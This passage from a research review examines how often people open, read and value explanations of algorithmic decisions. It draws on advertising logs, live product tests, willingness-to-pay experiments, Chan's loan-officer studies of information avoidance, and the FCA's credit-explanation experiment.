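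Online advertisements provide the largest logs. Many carry the AdChoices icon, a small blue triangle that links to information about the advertisement and choices about targeting. In the Digital Advertising Alliance's *AdChoices Consumer Awareness and Attitudes Survey* (2026), 67% of 1,003 American adults said they had clicked on it, and 23% said they did so regularly. Early logs showed very few clicks. MediaPost reported 100,000 clicks on 5 billion advertisements, or 0.002%, and ClickZ's *Few Opt Out of Behavioral Ads* gave about one click per 28,500 advertisements, or 0.0035%.

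The survey figure is a share of people and the log figure is a share of advertisements, so they conflict less than they seem to. Someone who sees 50 of these icons a day and clicks on one in 28,500 will click about once every 19 months, so many people could have clicked once or twice over the years. But if 23% of people clicked even once a month, the click rate would be at least four times as high as in the logs.

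Clicking may have become more common since then. Parks Associates, a market research firm, found that only 5% of people knew the icon in 2011 and 6% in 2013, so most of those who didn't click in the early years had probably never noticed it. In 2026, 85% said they recognised it, but only 58% picked its correct function from three options, so some who remember clicking on it may be thinking of something else. The advertising industry commissioned the 2026 survey and has an interest in the icon looking popular.

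People don't want an explanation of every advertisement. Lee, Logas and colleagues, in *When and Why Do People Want Ad Targeting Explanations?*, installed a browser extension for 60 people and asked them over four weeks about advertisements they had just seen. Participants wanted an explanation for 1,281 of 4,251 advertisements, or 30%. Surprise was the strongest predictor, with each extra point on a five-point scale of how unexpected the advertisement was roughly tripling the odds of wanting an explanation. These are still stated preferences, but they are about specific advertisements rather than advertising in general.

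People who open an explanation may learn little from it. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48,511 "Why am I seeing this ad?" notices that users in Germany received on four platforms. YouTube's notices were mostly generic, and experiments showed that they left out some of the criteria advertisers had used. Some notices on X said only that the reason was not available. Someone who reads a few notices like these has good reason to stop opening them, even if they would like a proper explanation.

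Platforms can also limit how often people view explanations. Lipson, in *Facebook blocks users from checking how multiple adverts target them*, found that Facebook temporarily blocked its explanations for users who checked several advertisements within a few minutes. Usage logs would then understate the interest of the most curious users.

### Time spent and where people look

People can open an explanation without reading it, so some researchers measure how long they spend looking at it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, compared ways of presenting explanations and found that many participants hardly looked at them. The 283 online participants each predicted whether 15 real university students would graduate or drop out, based on the students' grades, family background and tuition debt. For each student, participants made a first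 choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Depending on the group, the suggestion came with no explanation, highlighted data, a bar chart or a text. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

Participants took a median of 5.9 seconds to make their final choice, and in 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it.

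The hidden instruction probably makes people seem to read less than they do. It appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and the researchers concede that they hid it too well. Participants took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, and someone who has just reached the same answer has little need to study the AI's reasons.

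Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took over 20 seconds, so quick participants were not simply careless. People may have spent longer on harder cases. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it. But always following the AI would have given 73% accuracy, so participants could have improved this much without reading any explanation.

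When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their minds 43% of the time. Those who spent longer on the final choice were slightly more likely to switch, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Time spent on the first choice mattered more, and those who spent longer on it were less likely to switch.

The format of the explanation had a stronger association with switching. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart, though both estimates are very imprecise. For the text, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. Participants also spent four times as long on their final choice with a text as with no explanation, but reading a text takes time. The researchers tested texts and bar charts in a later round with a different AI model, so the format may not be the only cause of the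 difference.

Eye tracking can exclude time when an explanation is on screen but the person is looking at something else. In the tutoring study by Bahel and colleagues, students who got the explanation automatically looked at it for 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds for those who had to click. They looked at the first page for between 5 and 40 seconds the first few times it appeared, but for 5 seconds or less from the fourth time on. Parts of the page were the same for every hint, so they may have looked less because they already knew what it contained.

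A long look can also be a sign of difficulty. Two students in the group with the button studied the later pages for far longer than anyone else, and both learned very little. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) examined a tool for checking whether a model is fair. How often people clicked or hovered over explanations did not predict how well they understood the tool, because curious and confused people did the same things. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tested labels on news articles that AI had helped to write. Readers' eyes rested longer on each point when the label was one line long than when it was detailed, possibly because the short label left them wondering what the AI had done.

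People who look at an explanation may look less at the evidence. When AI advice on nurses' shifts came with explanations, expert users looked relatively more at the advice and less at the shift plan, according to *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026). That saves time if the advice is good, but a user who doesn't check the plan may miss a mistake.

### Randomised tests on live products

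The main advantage of a live test is that it can show what an explanation causes, which is hard to tell from logs of user behavior. Microsoft's website office.com suggests documents that a user may want to open and displays a short reason with each one. In a study of the site's logs, *Understanding User Behavior For Document Recommendation*, Xu, Awadallah and colleagues (2020) found that users clicked most often on documents with the reason "a colleague commented" and least often on those with "someone shared this with you". But people comment on documents they are currently working on together, and a user might open such a document whatever reason the site displayed.

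For two weeks in August 2019, the researchers therefore had the site choose at random among the four most suitable true reasons for each document it suggested to a sample of users. For documents that a colleague had both shared and commented on, they could then compare how users responded to each reason. Mentioning the comment no longer produced clearly more clicks than most other reasons, so its apparent advantage had come mainly from the documents themselves.

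Another result reversed when the comparison was randomised. The researchers measured how often users who wanted a suggested document opened it from the suggestions rather than by another route, such as an email. In the simple comparison, this share was highest for "shared" documents and lowest for "commented" ones. In the randomised comparison, users were more likely to open the same kind of document from the suggestions if the site mentioned the comment.

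The least effective reason was that the user had opened the document before, which people mostly know already. An explanation that repeats the obvious may have little effect even if users would value a more informative one. Random changes in the wording affected behaviour, so at least some users must have been reading the reasons. But the test can't show whether a reason is better than none, because it had no group without explanations. The researchers worried that leaving them out would make the site worse for those users.

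Habit affects these measures too. When the suggestions already included the document a user wanted, the user opened it some other way 27% of the time. If people overlook a shortcut to the document they want, they will probably overlook many explanations as well.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week Netflix test on tens of millions of mobile app users, including a group that saw no explanations. Some users saw a line written by a language model that described a recommended title and compared it with something they had watched. These users watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them, and 0.3% more of their sessions ended with them finding something to play. Both effects were statistically significant.

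The increase in successful sessions is about the same size as Blendle's non-significant increase in articles opened. The outcomes differ, but the comparison shows that a company may need many users to detect effects this small. The Netflix line also described the film's genre and tone as well as giving a reason for the recommendation, so a plain description might have worked equally well. Watching more new films does not show that users understood the recommendations, or wanted to.

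### Why people leave explanations unread

In the two tutoring studies, the researchers asked the students who never opened an explanation why they hadn't, and the students gave different reasons that the logs alone would not show. Of the nine in the 2024 study, three had not noticed the button, two didn't want to be distracted and four saw no need for an explanation. The six in the 2019 study said that the hint was clear enough or that they hadn't wanted it.

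Apart from not noticing, most of these reasons fit a simple calculation. Reading is worthwhile if

chance that it changes what the person does × benefit of the change > cost of reading

Suppose the loan applicant values her time at $15 an hour. Reading a notice about an advertisement takes 20 seconds, which costs her about 8 cents. If the notice has a 1% chance of leading her to change a setting, and the change is worth $2 to her, the expected gain is 2 cents. She skips the notice, though she may sincerely believe that advertisers should provide one.

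After a loan refusal, by contrast, the applicant should read the explanation. Reading it carefully takes 10 minutes, or $2.50 worth of her time. If she has a 5% chance of finding a mistake, such as a mistyped balance, and correcting it is worth $500, the expected gain is $25. None of the logs described here come from credit decisions, so they are a poor guide to what refused applicants do.

Suppose the bank also makes routine decisions about her, such as yearly reviews of her credit limit, and these have always seemed right. She puts the chance of a costly mistake at 0.1%, so the expected gain from reading an explanation is 50 cents, which is too little to justify reading it. If one decision in 50 surprises her, and she then puts the chance of a mistake at 5%, she will open 2% of the explanations. Each one she opens is worth $22.50 to her after the cost of reading, or an average of 45 cents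 per decision. A bank that saw 98% of the explanations go unread might remove them, and she would lose something she valued.

The calculation leaves out curiosity and the wish to avoid bad news, which also affect whether people read.

Some evidence suggests that people save explanations for when they need them. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) describes people who lived with a system that adjusted the temperature and recorded every change on a page they could consult. Two of them said they would use the page mainly to diagnose problems. Others checked whether the system was behaving as they expected, and one complained that it recorded too much. The role of surprise in the advertising study and the shorter time people took when the AI agreed with them also fit this reading. But people who simply trust a system until it does something odd would behave in much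 the same way.

Different data would help to tell the possible reasons apart.

| Why people don't open the explanation | Data that would support this |
|---|---|
| They haven't noticed it | Use rises when the button is more prominent, and non-users can't say where it is |
| It has little value to them | They see it without effort, but it changes nothing they do, and they don't mind losing it |
| Reading costs too much | Use rises when the explanation is shorter or appears automatically |
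| They already trust the system | Use falls as the system builds a good record, and they expect no mistakes when asked |
| They are keeping it in reserve | Use is concentrated after refusals and surprises, and they object to losing it even if they have never opened it |

Some people may leave explanations unopened because they trust the system, and others because they want the explanations in reserve. These two reasons are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict that people will open explanations after something goes wrong. To separate them, a company could tell some users that it plans to remove the explanations and ask what they would accept in return. People who only trust the system should accept less than people who want the explanations in reserve. The offer would need to be real, since answers to a hypothetical one would have the same problems as survey answers.

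Companies could also log signs that someone needs help. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) lists several, including repeated errors, long pauses, moving back and forth between pages, and clicking on things that do nothing. If a person shows these signs but never opens the explanation, they have probably missed it or given up on it. If they finish without trouble and never open it, they may not have needed it.

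## Will people pay for an explanation, and when do they avoid one?

The prices in König and colleagues' experiment on AI assistants were hypothetical, but other experiments have used real money. In one, people offered slightly more for advice that came with a sentence of explanation. But in another, about half of the participants declined a free explanation, and more did so when they could profit from not knowing what it contained.

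### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism

Suppose an explanation is worth 30 cents to someone in an experiment. If the researchers charge her whatever price she names, she will name less than 30 cents, hoping for a bargain. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, published in 1964, removes this temptation because she does not pay the price she names.

A participant names the highest price she would pay for an explanation. A computer then draws a price at random, say between 0 and 100 cents. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she buys the explanation at the drawn price. Otherwise, she keeps her money and gets no explanation.

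| Her bid | If the computer draws 20 cents | If the computer draws 40 cents | Average gain over all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents (too low) | She doesn't buy, and misses a gain of 10 cents | She doesn't buy | 2.5 cents |
| 30 cents (honest) | She buys and gains 10 cents | She doesn't buy | 4.5 cents |
| 50 cents (too high) | She buys and gains 10 cents | She buys and loses 10 cents | 2.5 cents |

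A low bid makes her miss bargains, and a high bid makes her buy at prices above what the explanation is worth to her. If all prices between 0 and 100 are equally likely, someone who bids b buys with probability b/100 and pays b/2 on average. If the explanation is worth v to her, then

average gain = (b / 100) × (v - b/2)

This is highest when b equals v, so she does best by bidding exactly what the explanation is worth to her. But small mistakes cost little. A bid off by 20 cents costs her 2 cents on average, and one off by 5 cents costs about an eighth of a cent, so she has little financial reason to think hard about whether her limit is 30 cents or 35.

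### Why people still bid wrongly

To check whether people understand the mechanism, researchers can use an object whose value everyone knows. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, gave students a card worth $2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it back. This applies the same mechanism to selling, so the best answer was $2, but only 16.7% of the students came within 5 cents of it. Some seemed to think they would receive the price they named, in which case asking for more than $2 makes sense. A buyer with the same misunderstanding would bid too little. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the result.

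Distraction makes bids worse. Drichoutis and Nayga (2019), in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, had students in Athens sell a card worth €5 while remembering either one letter or six. Students remembering six letters named prices that looked close to random, especially if they did poorly on a reasoning test. Unlike Cason and Plott, the researchers found no sign that students expected to receive the price they named. The effect of distraction matters for experiments on explanations because most take place online, where researchers can't see whether participants are doing something else at the same time.

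The mechanism is better for comparing two values than for measuring one. In *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, Späth (2023) gave 150 people in a German laboratory an object worth either 30 or 60 cents and asked for their selling price. Only 14 of them named a price that maximised their earnings. The average price was 54 cents for the 30-cent object and 73 cents for the 60-cent one. The order was right, but both averages were too high, and they differed by 19 cents instead of 30. People who spent longer reading the instructions did better, and Späth cites a field experiment in Uganda in which about 86% of participants bid correctly, so the mistakes are not inevitable.

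Bids for explanations are also hard to interpret because explanations have no usual price. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay* argues that people asked to name a price think of what similar goods cost. Someone bidding for an explanation of a loan prediction has no similar good to compare it with, and may take the range of possible prices as a hint about what to bid. Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis (2025), in *BDM Variance Pre-Analysis Plan*, point to strong evidence that this range affects bids, although in theory it should not. A finding that people would pay 40 cents for an explanation therefore means little by itself, but a finding that one group bids more than another under the same rules can be informative.

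### Advice with and without an explanation

In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) asked people to name a price for advice and varied whether the advice came with an explanation. The 449 American Mechanical Turk workers in the study ran an imaginary lemonade stand for 14 days. Each day they saw the price of lemons and a weather forecast and decided how many cups to make. They earned game coins worth 2 cents each.

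From the third day, after participants chose a number of cups, an advisor recommended a number, and they could switch to it or keep their own. The advice was equally good for everyone, but its description varied. One group saw only the algorithm's recommendation. A second also read that the recommendation used several years of data from lemonade stands. A third read that it used those data, their own previous sales and market demand. A fourth read about the data and that the advice was 90% certain. For a fifth group, the advice supposedly came from a human expert.

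On the last day, the researchers told participants that advice would no longer be free and asked what they would pay to keep receiving it. Those who had received no explanation offered 1.0 coins on average (about 2 cents), and those who had received one of the three explanations offered 1.8 (about 3.5 cents). The difference was statistically significant for the second and fourth groups and just short of significance for the third. Offers did not differ reliably among the three explanations.

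The participants were paying for advice, so the experiment shows only that an explanation made the advice more attractive. The explanations also gave them almost nothing they could use. People offered three-quarters more for the same advice because of a sentence saying it was based on years of sales data, which was false. The game simply gave participants the coming demand, apart from one deliberate failure.

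That sentence may have worked mainly by making the advisor seem trustworthy. On the seventh day, the advisor recommended ten cups and nobody wanted any lemonade. The share of participants who took its advice then fell by 41% among those without an explanation, but by only 16% in the third group and 21% in the fourth. Companies may therefore profit from adding explanations even if customers learn nothing from them. Ben David and colleagues also don't describe any rule, such as a randomly drawn price, under which participants would have done best by offering honestly, so the amounts offered are less reliable than the difference between the groups.

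### Loan officers who preferred not to know

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026), an economist at Harvard Business School, tested what happens when an explanation might reveal something uncomfortable. Lay people acted as loan officers for a private American lender, and some declined a free explanation, apparently because of what they might learn from it. Researchers call this information avoidance, which means declining free or nearly free information because of the consequences of knowing it.

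The paper's abstract gives the direction of the main results. Two summaries add figures: the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes a December 2025 version, and Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*. The preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), gives more detail on the design.

Each participant considered two real applicants, both unemployed, and could see details such as their race, gender and income. An AI system rated one applicant low risk and the other high risk. Under the registered plan, participants could approve a $10,000 loan for both applicants or for only one. The institute instead describes a single $10,000 loan to divide between them. In both accounts, participants chose between favouring the low-risk applicant, in line with the AI's ratings, and treating the two equally. The lender would act on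 a participant's response if the researchers picked it at random.

Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people through Prolific, an online panel. Half would receive a fixed bonus ($0.50, according to Altiorem), and the other half would receive $1.00 if the loan was repaid. The first group could therefore treat the applicants equally without losing money, while the second had a financial reason to follow the AI.

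About 80% of participants who had the choice asked to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% asked to see the explanation. The two groups probably overlap only partly, since under the plan only a minority of participants had a choice about the prediction. Still, the difference is large, and it fits the usage logs, in which many people relied on a system's output without opening the explanation.

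People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to ask for the prediction, which could help them earn it, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. When the experiment drew attention to checking the AI for fairness, the gap in avoidance was about 10 points. Altiorem also gives the 8.8 points as a 19.5% increase in avoidance, but that requires a base of about 45%, which is the share who looked at the explanation. The figure in points is therefore safer to use.

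Someone might decline free information because acting on it could cost her money. Suppose that following the AI earns a participant 20 cents more, on average, than treating the applicants equally, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI counted race against the high-risk applicant. If she knew it had, she would feel bad enough about following it to give up the 20 cents, but if she only suspects it, she can follow the AI without much guilt. Looking at the explanation therefore costs her 50% × 20 = 10 cents on average. With a fixed bonus, she would lose nothing by treating the applicants equally, so looking would cost her nothing.

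People whose one-dollar bonus depended on repayment might instead have skipped the explanation because it wouldn't help them earn the bonus. Chan tested this by replacing the applicants' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. The explanation still couldn't help people earn the bonus, but it could no longer reveal discrimination. The gap between the two groups almost vanished. It also shrank when the experiment presented the explanation as purely financial. This is good evidence that the extra avoidance came from what people feared they might learn about race and gender.

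Most of the people who skipped the explanation would probably have done so whatever their bonus. If the two groups were about the same size, the figures imply that roughly 51% of people with a fixed bonus skipped it, compared with 59% of those whose bonus depended on repayment. Some may not have wanted to discover discrimination even with no money at stake, but others probably wanted to finish the survey or saw no use for the information. The experiment shows that a financial interest can make people avoid explanations, but it doesn't show that this is the main reason explanations go unread.

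### When the explanation showed that race or gender counted

Some participants saw an explanation whether they wanted it or not. The explanation, produced with the SHAP method, could show that the applicant's race and gender had raised the predicted risk. Participants who learned this were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the applicants equally, a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. The result did not change when Chan accounted for how accurate participants thought the AI was, so they do not seem to have overruled the AI simply because they expected it to be wrong.

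People who avoided the explanation therefore had some reason to expect that it might change their decision. But on these figures it did so for only about one participant in 14. Roughly three-quarters still favoured the low-risk applicant after learning that race and gender had counted against the other applicant.

Some people take an explanation that mentions gender as a reason to discriminate. In another experiment with loan applications, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), some participants saw explanations showing that the AI used gender. Many of them wrote that they had tried to ignore gender, and some corrected the AI's predictions for women. But overall, explanations made the participants' decisions less equal between men and women. One participant agreed with a favourable prediction for a man because, according to the AI, men were more likely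 to complete their loans. The effect of such explanations on discrimination may depend on whether readers take the use of gender as a fault in the model or as a fact about borrowers.

### How other people judge those who don't look

Declining an explanation protects a person's conscience only if not knowing seems like an excuse. Chan also tested whether other people accept that excuse. Participants could reduce the bonus of another participant who had made a selfish decision. They made this choice for a person who knew that the AI took race into account, one who had no way of knowing, and one who could have found out but chose not to.

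According to Altiorem, participants took away an average of 13.3% of the earnings of people who were paid for repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out. The summary does not specify the comparison group, so this could mean that participants judged deliberate ignorance more harshly than unavoidable ignorance, or that they judged it more harshly than knowingly accepting a biased recommendation.

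Under the registered plan, participants paid 1 cent for every dollar they took away and could take away at most $10, so the heaviest punishment would cost them 10 cents. That is only slightly more than it costs to answer on a rating scale, so the penalties are better evidence of whom people blame than of how much they would sacrifice to punish them.

People seem to blame the person using the AI more than the AI itself. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people were less outraged when an algorithm refused loans to minority applicants than when a human did. Explaining how the algorithm had learned its bias from historical data made them even more forgiving. This kind of explanation makes the bias's origin sound innocent, whereas Chan's explanation told a decision-maker that race had counted against a particular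 applicant. A bank that wanted to limit anger might therefore prefer to explain where a bias came from rather than show whom it harmed.

### Why people undervalue an explanation they could use

Chan's second experiment removed the moral conflict and tested whether people recognise when an explanation would help them. The plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), was to recruit 1,000 people and have them guess whether a past borrower the AI had labelled high risk had repaid a loan. Participants could use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism to bid for a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label.

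The borrower had been out of work for two years. In the AI's training data, such a gap usually meant that the person had been fired. After their first bid, participants received a free private note saying that this borrower had spent that time on a professional training course. They then bid for the explanation again.

The note should have made the explanation more valuable. If the AI gave the label because of the gap, it had misjudged the borrower, but if it did so for another reason, such as heavy debts, the label could still be right. Suppose the gap and debts are equally likely to be the reason, and that a borrower with an innocent gap has a 70% chance of repaying if the reason was the gap but a 20% chance if it was debts.

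| What the participant has read | Best guess | Chance that the guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not repaid | 55% |
| Explanation only | Not repaid, whichever feature it names | 55% |
| Note only | Not repaid | 55% |
| Explanation and note | Repaid if the explanation names the gap, otherwise not repaid | 75% |

A participant who learns that the gap caused the label, but hasn't seen the note, will assume that the borrower was fired and leave her guess unchanged. If she has only the note, she knows the gap was innocent but not whether it affected the label, and the borrower is still slightly more likely to have defaulted than not. She changes her guess only when she has both. If a correct guess earns $1, the explanation is worth 20 cents to her once she has the note, but before that it can only satisfy her curiosity.

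Participants' average willingness to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6% after they received the note, when it should have risen. A participant who has just read an innocent reason for the gap may feel that the matter is settled, without asking whether the gap was behind the AI's negative assessment. To see the explanation's value, she has to imagine each explanation she might get and work out what she would do in each case, which economists call contingent reasoning.

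Another group received brief guidance that worked through the two cases and showed that the note matters only if the explanation names the gap. In this group, willingness to pay rose by 23.7%. People could therefore follow the logic once it was explained, but usually did not work it out themselves.

One weakness is that the note always came between the first and second bids. People may bid less the second time because they are bored or less curious, so some of the 25.6% fall may not be due to the note. But the group with guidance also bid twice in the same order, and its bids rose, so the difference between the two groups is more convincing than the fall alone.

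Guidance may also have raised bids by suggesting that the researchers considered the explanation valuable. The registered design allows a check on this, because half of the participants would see the explanation only after their guess was final, when it could no longer help them. If guidance raised their bids too, they were probably responding to the suggestion and not to the logic. Neither summary reports this group's bids separately.

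Mistakes about the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism are a smaller worry here. The experiment ran online, where people seem to find the mechanism hard. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an experiment on beliefs by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which participants found the mechanism harder than simple questions. But all of Chan's participants bid under the same mechanism, and the guidance covered the explanation and the note, not how to bid. Confusion could easily distort the average bid in cents, but it would not necessarily make one group's bids rise and the other's fall. The exact percentages are less certain because Späth's participants ordered two values correctly but understated the difference between them.

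### From paid participants to banks and applicants

Online participants earn more per hour if they finish quickly, which probably makes them less willing to read an optional explanation than people who care about the decision. The 45% rate of looking at explanations is therefore a poor estimate of the rate among loan officers. The effect of the bonus is more trustworthy because participants were randomly assigned to the two kinds of bonus, so both groups should have been equally impatient.

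The bonuses were also very small. A loan officer whose yearly pay depended on repayments would have much more to lose from an awkward explanation than a participant with a dollar at stake, and might be more likely to avoid one. But loan officers also have to answer to managers, regulators and rejected customers, who may ask why nobody checked. US law also requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, so somebody at the bank has to find out the reasons. These pressures work in opposite directions, and a larger bonus in an online experiment would not show which is stronger in a bank.

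The results are weaker evidence about applicants who were refused. Chan's loan officers avoided explanations when knowing about discrimination might cost them money. A refused applicant has no bonus to protect, and if her race counted against her, the explanation could give her grounds for a complaint. She might still leave it unread because she expects it to upset her, but neither experiment tested that reason.

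The second experiment may be more relevant to the applicant, although its participants were also judging someone else's loan. An applicant usually knows things about herself that the bank does not, such as why she was out of work or that her balance is $14,000, not $4,000. The explanation is valuable to her partly because she can combine it with what she knows. If she foresees this as poorly as Chan's participants did, she may leave the explanation unopened even though she is best placed to spot the mistake in it. But she knows her own history far better than participants knew a stranger's from a short note, and she has a loan at stake, so she may find it easier to imagine what the explanation could reveal.

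## Do the explanations people like help them judge a decision?

A refused applicant may find an explanation satisfying, feel that she understands the decision, and still miss a mistake in the decision. Questionnaires can show whether she likes the explanation, but researchers need to test whether it helps her judge the decision. Questionnaire and test results often differ. In a British experiment with 8,860 adults, people who read more about how a credit algorithm worked felt more confident about challenging it, but were worse on average at telling its right decisions from its wrong ones.

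### How researchers measure liking and understanding

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is a questionnaire from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), which defines satisfaction as how far users feel they understand a system. The version in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) has eight statements, which people rate on a five-point scale from "completely agree" to "completely disagree". One is "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works." People also rate whether the explanation "is satisfying" and "seems complete".

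The same study measured trust with another questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale. But *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust only where the trust is justified. If someone at the bank has mistyped the applicant's balance, a good explanation should make her trust the refusal less, but her lower score would make the explanation look like a failure.

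Trust scores also depend on more than the explanation. In the questionnaire study *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, people's trust in an AI system was more closely related to how accurate they thought it was than to how well they felt they understood it.

Tests of understanding take three main forms.

| Test | Example from the points model for loans | What a good score leaves open |
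|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Would the bank lend to someone with an income of $70,000 and a balance of $8,000? (No: 7 + 4 = 11 points) | Whether the person would notice a bad decision |
| Spot an error | Does the applicant challenge a refusal based on a mistyped balance? | Whether she would check if nobody had warned her about mistakes |
| Decide with the AI's help | Does the loan officer approve the right applicants after seeing the score and its explanation? | Whether the explanation helped, or just the score |

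### The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment

In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people spot errors. Each participant reviewed five credit card applications as if they were their own. For each one, they saw a profile, which they had to assume was true, and a letter from the lender with the decision and an explanation. They then accepted the decision, challenged it or said they didn't know. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for every correct answer.

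The algorithm was a simple decision tree the researchers had built from real credit files to predict missed payments. It got three of the five applications wrong.

| Application | Decision | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No debt collections or late payments | Approved | None |
| Four debt collections | Refused | None |
| No debt collections in the profile | Refused | Wrong data: the letter listed one debt collection |
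| One debt collection, income of £180,000 | Refused | Flawed logic: the algorithm relied on the debt collection alone |
| One late payment, heavy use of credit, income of £280,000 | Refused | Flawed logic: the algorithm ignored the income |

Participants received one of four explanations, chosen at random, and kept the same kind throughout:

- The data list gave all six items the lender held, such as income and late payments, with the average for past applicants and the source of each item.
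- The feature-based explanation gave only the items the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application.
- The combination added averages and sources to the feature-based explanation, but still left out the items the algorithm hadn't used.
- The combination with a rule also stated the exact rule, for example that the algorithm rejects anyone with more than 0.5 debt collections.

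The table shows the results for the data list and how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups scored.

| Result | Data list | Feature-based | Combination | Combination with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 82% | -3 | -4 | -7 |
| Accepted the right approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Accepted the right refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenged the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
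| Challenged reliance on one item | 77% | -6 | -6 | -18 |
| Challenged the ignored income | 51% | -11 | -15 | -20 |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The data list worked best on average because its readers were much better at challenging flawed logic. They accepted the correct refusal about as often as the other groups did, so they were not simply challenging every refusal. But they were slightly worse than two of the other groups at challenging incorrect data.

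That two-point difference probably understates the disadvantage. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) also reports the reasons people chose for their challenges. Among those who challenged the refusal based on wrong data, 69% of the data-list group correctly blamed the data, compared with 80% of the feature-based group. As a share of everyone in each group, about 64% with the data list challenged this refusal for the right reason, compared with about 76% with the feature-based explanation. In the ignored-income case, the equivalent shares were 31% with the data list and 16% with the feature-based explanation.

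Which explanation is better therefore depends on which mistakes are common. Going by how many people challenged each refusal, they would catch more mistakes with the feature-based explanation than with the data list only if wrong data caused more than about four in five mistakes. Every group in the experiment got an explanation, so the results can't show whether any of the four was better than none.

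The researchers' definition of a mistake is also debatable, because they counted a refusal as wrong if it did not match their own prediction of who would miss payments. The applicant who earned £280,000 had paid off only 2% of her credit and was using 80% of her limit, so a cautious person might reasonably have refused her. The wrong data was the only mistake participants could check. Still, all four groups saw the same profiles, so the explanations must have changed how willing people were to follow the algorithm.

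The question was how confident people would feel about disagreeing with a decision if they thought it was wrong, not how confident they were that they had judged it correctly. Someone could feel ready to complain about a decision but fail to notice when one is wrong.

People who learned which items mattered were better at identifying which change to a profile would most help an application. In the data-list group, 67% answered correctly, and the other groups scored 16 to 18 points higher. However, these groups were worse at judging whether the algorithm should have done what it did. All groups did badly when asked about the algorithm's role. Every letter stated that the algorithm did not make decisions on its own, but only 46% of people with the data list, and about 34% of those with the rule, chose the correct description.

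### Why did more explanation lead to worse judgement?

Belton and colleagues suggest two causes, though they did not design the experiment to test either. One is that mistakes are harder to spot when there is more information. The other is that people who can see an algorithm's logic check whether it followed that logic and forget to ask whether the logic is sensible.

The amount of information could explain the results for wrong data. The data list had six rows and 18 entries besides the row labels, and the false debt collection was in one of those entries. The feature-based explanation had only one row of three entries, so the false number was hard to miss. But the explanations were just as long for the applicant with an income of £180,000, and there the people who saw the longest one did best. Length alone therefore can't explain why people missed flawed logic.

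The idea that people check the logic instead of questioning it has better support. Some participants saw the combination with the rule and others saw it without, so comparing the two groups shows the rule's effect. Adding the rule reduced correct challenges from 71% to 59% when the algorithm relied on one item, from 36% to 31% when it ignored the income, and slightly, from 95% to 93%, when the data were wrong. A reader could confirm that one debt collection is more than 0.5 and feel the matter was settled, without looking back at the profile, which showed no debt collections.

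Differences between the letters may be a third cause, which the researchers don't discuss. In the two cases of flawed logic, only the data list repeated the applicant's high income, next to an average of £43,166. The list also came with a warning that the algorithm did not always consider everything on it. In the other groups, people had to remember the income from the profile and notice that it was missing from the letter. This could explain why they did worse even without the rule. But it can't explain the harm from adding the rule, because both versions of the combination left out the income.

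The researchers could separate these causes experimentally by adding a line to the feature-based explanation stating that the applicant's income was £280,000 and that the algorithm had not used it. If people then did as well as those given the data list, the missing income was probably the problem. If they still accepted the refusal, seeing the logic probably discouraged them from questioning it.

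### Transparent models and missed mistakes

Belton and colleagues were following up on a surprising result from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018; final version 2021). In four experiments, 3,800 Americans on Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw how the model calculated each price, while others saw only the result. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, but its predictions were almost always the same either way.

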